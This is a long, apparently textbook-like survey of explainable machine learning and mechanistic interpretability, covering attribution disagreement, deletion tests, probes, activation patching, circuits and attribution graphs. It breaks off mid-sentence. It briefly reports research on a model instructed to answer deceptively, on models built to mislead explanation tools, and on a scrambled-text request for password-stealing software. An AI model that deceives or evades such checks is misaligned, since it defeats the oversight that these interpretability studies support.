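Many users run several methods and hope that they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes how 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies work. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used more than one method to explain an output, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Almost all of them thought that raw scores from different methods were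 not comparable, so they looked at the top inputs, their order and the signs of their scores.

Krishna and colleagues measured these kinds of agreement for six methods on four datasets. One model predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of similar pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, was only 0.001.

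In one study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, saw pairs of explanations for the same output and were asked which they would rely on. In about two thirds of the responses, people said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Feature-importance methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Gradients and Shapley values measure different things, so a refused applicant's income can have a gradient of 0 and a large Shapley value. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation is a statistic that summarises a complicated function, and that researchers rarely discuss which human question it answers. Similarly, the mean and median income of a town differ, and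 the choice between them depends on what someone wants to know. A user who decides on the question first can often rule out most of the methods without comparing their results.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training. This may give users more consistent explanations, but agreement that developers have trained for is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

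### Removing the top-scored inputs

Another test is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and run the model again. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two versions. In single deletion, the user removes one input at a time and checks whether the change in the output is proportional to that input's score. In incremental deletion, the user removes the top input, then the top two, and so on. If the scores are right, the output should change quickly at first. An insertion test adds inputs back instead, for example by starting from a blurred photograph and restoring the pixels with the highest scores first.

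Single deletion can make reasonable scores look wrong. The earlier applicant had both a steady income and a guarantor, either of which was enough for the loan. Compared with an applicant who has neither, the income and the guarantor each get a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing only one of them doesn't change the decision. Incremental deletion handles this case better because it goes on to remove both inputs, which reverses the decision.

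A harder problem is how to remove an input, since most models need a value for every one. Testers replace pixels with grey or blurred patches, and words with blanks. These altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the removed input mattered or because the network handles strange inputs badly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) points out that a network's response to such inputs depends partly on the random weights it had before training. Two equally accurate networks could therefore get different test results for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

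Hase and colleagues compared five ways of replacing words and found that some produced stranger inputs than others, so choosing the method carefully helps. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that, for images, replacements that remove more information also make the image less natural. Insertion tests start from an unnatural image, so they favour explanations whose first few pixels make it look normal again, whether or not those pixels caused the original output.

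A better-known solution is to remove the top-scored inputs from all the training data, train a new model and see how much accuracy it loses. Hooker and colleagues called this "remove and retrain". Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, its accuracy doesn't drop just because they are unfamiliar. But it is a different model and may rely on different inputs. If the lender removes income, the new model may learn to infer it from people's jobs and stay just as accurate, even though the original model relied on income. The test shows which information the remaining inputs can't replace, but not necessarily what the original model used. It also requires access to the training data and a new training run for every set of removed inputs. Krishna and colleagues note that people often use explanations without such access.

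With data like loan applications, users can avoid some of these problems by choosing realistic replacement values. Setting an applicant's income to zero while leaving their mortgage in place describes someone who probably does not exist. Raising their income from $10,000 to $40,000 describes a plausible applicant, and the result shows whether the higher income would change the model's decision, which the applicant might want to know.

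### Whether a score predicts the effect of a change

People often use scores to answer this kind of question without running the model again. If income has a positive score, they conclude that earning more would help, and if it has a score of zero, they conclude that income doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither conclusion is safe for any method with two properties:

- *Completeness:* the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output for the reference inputs.
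- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is the same as if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and researchers usually count this in their favour.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user knows a feature's score and must choose between two hypotheses about a model: that the output rises when the applicant's income rises a little, or that it falls. The user may follow any rule for turning scores into a decision, including one with an element of chance. The rule has two measures of success. Its specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The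 theorem is that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every possible rule. Users can reach 1 without looking at the scores at all. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0. So in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

Two small models show why. Both use only income, in tens of thousands of dollars, and the reference is an applicant with no income:

- model 1 = income / 4
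- model 2 = 2/3 × income − 5/3 × max(0, income − 3)

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0 |

For an applicant with an income of 4, completeness gives income a score of 1 in both models, because the output is 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference. Yet a rise in income helps the applicant in model 1 and hurts them in model 2, which might describe a subsidised loan for people on modest incomes. Any rule that uses only the score to predict whether the output rises or falls must answer "falls" with the same probability, p, for both models. It is right about model 1 with probability 1 − p and about model 2 with probability p. These add up to 1, so the rule's lowest probabilities of being right when a rise in income helps and when it hurts cannot add up to more than 1.

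The full proof extends this to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both. They construct models that depend on a single input, so that linearity gives this input the score it would have in a one-input model. By completeness, that score depends on the average output for the reference inputs. They can then give the score any value by changing the model only far from the applicant, where the reference inputs are. The problem comes from the reference, which makes the score depend on parts of the model that the question is not about.

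The proof requires that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range the user is asking about. The model must also come from a family, such as ordinary neural networks, that can represent functions made of a few straight pieces.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For one very simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong about the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and explained 20 examples per network. They varied each tested feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the model's output. They compared the results with the scores' predictions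 of whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because these networks were simple enough that their behaviour near an input also held further away from it. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

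These results show that the importance score measures something different from what the user asked about. The score itself can still be correct, as in both small models, where income did add 1 point compared with the reference applicant. The theorem also does not cover some questions and models. For a linear model, all these methods show how each input affects the output. For a small enough change, the gradient is always right, because it measures the effect of such changes. Users who know more about the model can do better than guessing. For example, a guarantee from the lender that a higher income never lowers the model's output would rule out model 2, although an applicant with that guarantee would hardly need the importance score.

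Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this last point in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if, added to the model's output, it further reduces the complexity of the set of models the user still considers possible. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, because such a function can change direction just past the point where its slope is measured. They become informative if the slopes are known to be small and to change slowly. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties or state a region in which the explanation holds. They doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act without this information.

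### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own advice is to define the task precisely and then query the model. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, the user can try n random values within that range and report an effect if any of them produces one. This test never reports an effect that is not there, and it finds a real one with probability of at least

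1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough to find an effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, so the same test needs roughly 20,000 queries for ten inputs.

An applicant who wants to know how one or two changes would affect the decision doesn't need feature importance. The lender can rerun the network with, for example, an income of 40,000 dollars and report the result, which is the kind of answer that the European Court of Justice said a national court could accept. Importance scores are more useful when a model has hundreds of inputs and nobody can try every combination, because they can suggest which inputs to test first. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other testing and debugging methods.

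Even in this role, a score of zero is a poor reason to skip an input, as the approval example showed when nobody in the reference group had arrears. Users who rely on scores should therefore ask which reference inputs were used and why. Auditors have a further reason to test the model directly, because Günther and colleagues note that developers can build models that mislead explanation tools.

### The logic-based criticism of SHAP

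In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) object to SHAP's definition itself. They define relevance logically. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any input is removed. They argue that an input should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

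SHAP can do the opposite. One of their examples has two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Consider the case A = 1 and B = 1. A = 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, so A is relevant and B is not. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely as references. The average output is 0.75 before either value is known. Learning A first raises it to 1, adding 0.25. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and then learning A lowers it to 1, subtracting 0.25. A's average contribution is therefore 0, and B's is 0.25. Someone reading these scores would conclude that B mattered and A did not. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem does not depend on this unusual table. They think researchers should reassess the most important conclusions they have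 drawn from SHAP.

The zero partly comes from averaging. The score for A is 0.5 when the only reference is A = 0, B = 0, and −0.5 when it is A = 0, B = 1. Against each of the other two references it is 0, so the four scores average to 0. Looking at the spread of scores, as Merrick and Taly recommend, would reveal that A mattered. But B still scores 1 against the first reference, so looking at the scores separately does not remove the disagreement about B.

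Létoffé and colleagues propose a fix that keeps Shapley's formula but changes the quantity it divides. They use 1 if a set of inputs is sufficient and 0 if it is not, instead of the average output when the inputs in the set are known. In the example, A then scores 1 and B scores 0. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these scores by sampling. They compared its feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits, and was below 0.5 on most datasets. nuSHAP was slower than SHAP on the smallest datasets, but on the digits it took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281.

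The comparison shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but it does not show which ranking is more useful. The new scores are never negative, so an applicant cannot learn from them whether an input helped or hurt. For models with numerical outputs, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different output. A strict guarantee covers every possible combination of inputs, including ones that describe people who could not exist. SHAP's independent filling is often criticized for the same reason.

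For complex models, nuSHAP cannot check every combination in a reasonable time, so it searches for exceptions in a sample of inputs or in the training data. It may therefore treat a set of inputs as sufficient when there are exceptions it did not find.

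## Finding the internal mechanism by intervention

To learn how a model gets from its inputs to its output, researchers have to study its internal activations, and the easiest way to start is with a probe. They record one layer's activations on many examples and train a small classifier on them to predict some property of each example, such as whether a statement is true. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare a probe to a thermometer inserted into the network and point out that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it.

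### Why a probe is not enough

The model may not use the information at all. Two small networks make this easy to see. Both apply the approval rule, in which A = 1 means a steady income, B = 1 means no arrears, and an output of 1 means approval. They use the function ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

- Network One: y = ReLU(A + B − 1)
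- Network Two: y = u − w, where u = ReLU(A) and w = ReLU(A − B)

Both networks output 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. Any Shapley values calculated from these four combinations are therefore the same for both networks.

Suppose again that everyone in the lender's records has either a steady income or arrears, but not both. In Network Two, u is 1 for everyone with a steady income and 0 for everyone with arrears, so a probe on u can predict arrears perfectly. But B does not appear in the formula for u, so the probe succeeds only because income and arrears are correlated in these records. In the same records, w is 0 for every applicant, so a probe on w can't distinguish applicants with arrears from those without, even though arrears can affect the output only through w.

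As *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts, Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that a probe can accurately detect a property that the model does not need for its task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues turned probing into an intervention by removing the information a probe had found and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. To find out how arrears affect an approval in Network Two, a researcher can proceed as follows, writing each applicant as (A, B):

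1. Choose two inputs that differ only in arrears, here the approved applicant (1, 1) and the refused applicant (1, 0).
2. Run the network on (1, 0) and save the activations, which are u = 1 and w = 1.
3. Run the network on (1, 1), where u = 1 and w = 0, but overwrite one of these activations with its saved value.
4. Compare the output with the normal output of 1.
5. Repeat for the other activation.

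Replacing u changes nothing, because u is 1 for both applicants. Replacing w changes the output from 1 to 0, so arrears act through w. The researcher can do the same with (0, 1), an applicant with neither arrears nor a steady income.

| Activation replaced in the run on (1, 1) | Output with the value from (1, 0) | Output with the value from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network One's only unit | 0 | 0 |
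| u in Network Two | 1 | 0 |
| w in Network Two | 0 | 1 |

Network One processes both inputs in a single unit. In Network Two, unit u raises the score for income, and unit w cancels that increase if the applicant has arrears.

This difference matters for inputs outside the original four combinations. Suppose a clerk enters A = 2 for someone with two steady jobs and no arrears. In Network One, the second job adds another point, so the output is 2. In Network Two, it raises both u and w by 1, so the output stays at 1. If the lender sets the loan size in proportion to the output, this applicant will get twice as much under Network One. The networks' Shapley values are identical, so they don't reveal this. An auditor could discover it without looking inside the networks, by running both on (2, 1), but would have to think of trying that input.

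Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch between probes and patching in a vision transformer, an image model that divides a picture into squares and processes each square as a token. They had trained it to count black shapes on a blank background, which it did perfectly. In the last layers, a probe on a square containing a shape predicted the total number of shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but patching that square did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but patching did change the answer. For example, one picture contained a single shape, and another contained the same shape and a second one. When Huang and Chang copied the shared shape's activations from the picture with two shapes into the picture with one, the model's count changed from 1 to 2.

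They suggest that the model gathers the count into a separate summary token in the middle layers, and that by the last layers it no longer reads the squares. They call this explanation preliminary, and the evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of pictures. Probes and interventions can also agree in one model and disagree in another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes found the relevant information in two models that process both images and text, but intervening at the same layers had the intended effect in only one. Running probes on every layer takes much less compute than intervening on every layer, so it makes sense to use probes to decide where to intervene.

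### What to put in place of an activation

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets an activation to zero. Zeroing w has no effect for the approved applicant (1, 1), because w is already zero. For the refused applicant (1, 0), it changes the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who tested only approved applicants could wrongly conclude that the network does not use w.

Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average. If the four combinations are equally common, the average of w is 0.25, and substituting it lowers the approved applicant's output from 1 to 0.75. In the lender's records, where income and arrears go together, the average of w is 0, so mean ablation doesn't change the output. The result depends on which inputs the researcher averages over, much as Shapley values depend on the reference input.

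Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend patching from a chosen input over either kind of ablation, because it can isolate one aspect of a prompt. For example, suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component could disrupt the answer because the component helps identify the landmark, or because it responds to the text being in English or stating a fact. Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" instead keeps the language and type of sentence the same, so any change must come from the landmark. But this method finds only what differs between the prompts. In Network Two, patching from (1, 0) could never reveal that u matters, since both applicants have a steady income.

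The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the activation is necessary. Copying the other way, which they call denoising, tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Suppose a lender's network has separate units for a steady income and a guarantor, and approves a loan if the applicant has either. If an applicant has both, noising either unit alone changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. If an applicant has neither, denoising either unit leads to approval, so this experiment identifies both. If the network instead requires both an income and a guarantor, noising either unit leads to rejection, but denoising one unit at a time changes nothing.

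Researchers also have to choose how to measure the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing this measure, or how the prompt is corrupted, could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In one of the best-known applications of these methods, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, picks the right name in a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification. They measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences,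 the difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time.

For comparison, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and there was no obvious answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with its average over these sentences. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. They had also tried setting the activation to zero (zero ablation), but the results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average activation. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little information, since they all contain a repeated name.

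Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along the route to one chosen destination. They found heads with three main jobs:

- *Name mover heads* attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise the score of that name as the next word.
- *S-inhibition heads* make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, the subject "John".
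- *Duplicate token heads* and induction heads signal that "John" has appeared before, and where.

Together, these heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. Here the induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", rather than continuing a repeated pattern as they usually do.

The full circuit contains 26 attention heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the others, the average difference between the two names' scores was still 87% of the original. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because they left the layers of ordinary units intact, and the model could not do the task when they removed all of those layers after the first. A smaller circuit with fewer types of heads recovered a similar share, so recovering most of the behaviour does not show that a circuit is complete or that no other would do as well.

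The circuit also contains eight *backup name mover heads*. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the regular name movers at once, the difference between the names' scores fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. This ablation alone might have led someone to conclude that the name movers were unimportant. Two other heads consistently lower the score of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident.

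Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake, much as the formulas for Networks One and Two predict different outputs for (2, 1). If the model rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. These results support the circuit, although they acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without it.

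### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Attention heads and neurons are convenient parts to study, but they may not be the right ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The first step is difficult because individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons.

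A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this. It takes the activations of one layer, calculates a strength for each of thousands of internal features, and rebuilds the activations from them:

rebuilt activations = f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + ...

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any given input, and dᵢ is its direction, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. In a simple version, training minimises

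(activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + ...)

where λ sets how strongly training favours using only a few features. Afterwards, people or language models label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

This method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, that only a few concepts are relevant at once, and that nothing important is lost when the activations are rebuilt. None of these assumptions is certain, and a feature with a clear label may still have little effect on the model's behaviour.

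In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to test whether a model relied on the information a probe had found. Gemma 2 9B judged factual statements true or false after instructions to answer deceptively, and the probe detected whether a statement was true. Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 internal features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists. Ablating features near the top of both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they ablated. Ablating the same number of features from near the top of only the probe's list flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

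Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. But most of the features that best matched the probe had little influence. Ablating the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, regardless of whether the statements were true.

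An SAE describes a layer's activations but not how the network calculates them. A transcoder comes closer to describing the calculation because it learns to predict the output of a layer of ordinary units from that layer's input, also using a few active features at a time. Researchers can then trace connections from one layer's features to the next without going through the original units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of their own layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features to follow, but makes the transcoder less like the original network in structure.

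### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used their transcoder to draw attribution graphs. These graphs trace how a language model arrived at one token on one prompt, and each step depends on an assumption.

| Step | What researchers do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Put the transcoder in place of the layers of ordinary units | The transcoder gets its results in roughly the way the original layers do |
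| Correct | Add the transcoder's errors on this prompt back in, and fix the attention heads' targets at those of the original run | The errors, and the reasons why heads attended where they did, are not the main part of the story |
| Score | Multiply each active feature's activation by its weight on each later feature | Inactive features can be left out |
| Prune | Drop features with little influence on the output | What remains is enough to explain the output |
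| Group | Put similar features together and label the groups | The labels describe what the features do |
| Intervene | Change features in the original model and check the effects against the graph | Changing whole groups at once is a fair test |

The correction is necessary because the transcoder is only a rough approximation. In an 18-layer model, the largest version gave the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. After the correction, the output matches exactly on the prompt under study, but only because the error terms make up the difference. In some graphs, these terms account for almost everything, leaving little to interpret. When someone asked a model to write password-stealing software in scrambled text, nearly all the parts of the graph that came from the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

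A graph for "36+59=" shows the method succeeding. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, some features responded to the last digits, 6 and 9, and led to features for numbers ending in 5. Others estimated the total at about 92. Together these two paths produced 95. Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But when they did the same to the features for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91, where similar reasoning would predict 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of what happens on them.

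Wider tests gave similarly mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the version with the transcoder, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. They usually tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier for a graph to pass.

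A graph that leaves out inactive features can also leave out the reason for an output. For the approved applicant (1, 1) in Network Two, w is zero, so a graph would show only income acting through u. It would omit the applicant's clean record, even though the network would refuse the loan without that record. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case in questions about people. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. When a model invents an answer about someone unfamiliar, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. To find them, the researchers had to compare prompts about real and invented people, as in activation patching.

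Fixing the attention heads' targets similarly limits what the graph can explain. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not explain how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that depended on where the heads attended. The GPT-2 circuit, which consists entirely of attention heads, explains more about this kind of behaviour, but finding it took a separate investigation.

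Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers outside Anthropic, including some at Google DeepMind and the research organisation EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method.

### Labelling the graphs automatically

Grouping and labelling the features in one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a language model, to do this for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They tested it on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model can answer by first recalling Texas and then its capital, Austin. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of the 100 graphs.

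GPT-5 mini also saw the question, so it could have worked out the intermediate step without the graph. Patel and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found by hand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the GPT-2 name circuit, described its name mover and S-inhibition heads without running any experiments. In tests on well-known examples, a language model could therefore appear to discover a mechanism that it had only read about.

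Automation could be more useful for deciding which graphs to study. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model choose the 10 most interesting. They judged two worth presenting. In one, the model being studied continued a sentence about a highway following "the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active even though the text had not mentioned water. Patel and colleagues suggest the model was planning ahead for a phrase like "Fork of the Flathead River", but the graph is only a starting point for testing this.

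Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping differently in *ADAG*. Their system grouped ordinary neurons by which input tokens activated them and which output tokens they promoted, and used language models to describe the groups. It also recovered the two steps in the Dallas example. It could work without transcoders because the same research group had earlier found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE features. This casts some doubt on whether researchers must undo superposition before tracing a circuit.

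### Importance scores for internal parts

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation, which is too slow for large models with millions of them. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The clean activation comes from the prompt that produces the behaviour, while the corrupted activation and the gradient of the output with respect to it come from the contrasting prompt. The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward run. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

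Attribution patching is feature importance applied to activations. It is integrated gradients with a single gradient instead of an average, and the contrasting prompt serves as the reference input. Like plain gradients, it can miss the effect of a large change when a small change has no effect. In Network One, let the clean input be (1, 1) and the contrasting input (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 for the contrasting input, where a small change has no effect, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. Copying in the clean sum, 1, would change the output from 0 to 1.

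Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of such failures, in which attribution patching misses components that matter, and modified the method to reduce them. They recommend using it as a first filter before activation patching, as Nanda also intended. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy tested attribution patching and found that it beat existing automatic methods of finding circuits, even though those methods used activation patching.

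The scores in an attribution graph also follow this pattern, since each is a feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which implicitly compares the activation with zero. For the refused applicant (1, 0) in Network Two, B is 0, so its contribution to w is 0 × −1 = 0, and arrears drop out of the graph although they caused the refusal. Comparing with a different reference, such as an applicant without arrears, would have shown their effect.

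Arora and colleagues calculate their scores with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older XAI method. It can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same outputs, which integrated gradients cannot do. This is an advantage here because such networks can work differently inside.

An attribution graph explains a particular decision by assigning importance scores to internal features. Researchers validate the graph causally only in the last step, when they change those features in the original model. If they skip that step, the graph's account of the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

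## Checking a claimed mechanism

An intervention can show that a part of a network affects the output. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism usually also say what the part does, which other parts it works with and, often, that no other part does the same job. These claims need separate tests, and a proposed mechanism can pass one and fail another.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

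Wang and colleagues judged their GPT-2 circuit for names by three criteria. Let F(X) be the average score on a task when researchers ablate everything outside a set of parts X. For a circuit C in a network M, the criteria are:

- *Faithfulness:* F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit alone does the task about as well as the whole network.
- *Completeness:* for every set K of parts of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K). If the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task, removing the same parts from both should do the same damage. (This is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients with the same name.)
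- *Minimality:* for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K for which removing v as well as K changes the score. Every part therefore matters in at least one situation.

Consider again a network that approves anyone with a steady income or a guarantor. Unit p responds to the income, unit q responds to the guarantor, and unit r responds to the applicant's postcode but has no effect on the output. If researchers test three candidate circuits on applicants who have both an income and a guarantor, they get these results:

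| Candidate circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | No | Yes |
| p and q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p, q and r | Yes | Yes | No |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing p leaves it empty, while the whole network still approves the loan through q. Trying every set K is easy with two or three units. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which give about 67 million possible sets, so researchers can only test a sample or search for the worst case.

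Barez and colleagues recommend related measures that compare the circuit with the rest of the network:

- necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit ablated) / (normal score)
- sufficiency = (score with everything else ablated) / (normal score)

For applicants with both an income and a guarantor, unit p has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. In practice, they write, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They also recommend measuring specificity, which is the circuit's effect on the behaviour being explained as a share of its effects on all the behaviours tested. Otherwise, a part that the network needs for all its behaviours could be mistaken for the mechanism behind one of them.

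### Testing what a part does

A circuit can meet all these criteria even if researchers have misunderstood what its parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test their account of the parts as well. Researchers work out which activations they could swap without changing the network's behaviour if the account were right, then make the swaps and check whether the behaviour changes.

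Network Two from the previous section calculates u − w, where u = ReLU(A) and w = ReLU(A − B). A = 1 means a steady income and B = 1 means no arrears. Suppose someone claims that w simply records arrears. If so, replacing w's value with its value for any other applicant with arrears should not change the output. But w is 1 for the refused applicant (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0), who also has arrears. Copying this 0 into the run on (1, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, so the claim is false. A corrected claim is that w records arrears in people with a steady income, and no swap allowed under that claim changes the output.

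Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another small model checks whether parentheses balance.

A vague claim can pass the test easily. If the claim is only that w depends in some way on both income and arrears, it permits swaps only between identical applicants, which never change anything. The result also depends on the inputs. In the lender's records, everyone with a steady income has no arrears and everyone else has arrears, so w is 0 for every applicant and even the false claim passes.

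An interchange intervention can also test whether swaps that *should* change the output do so. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable V and match V to some of the network's activations, H. They then take two inputs, a base b and a source s. They run the algorithm on b but give V the value it has on s, and run the network on b but give H the value it has on s. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns this into a score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

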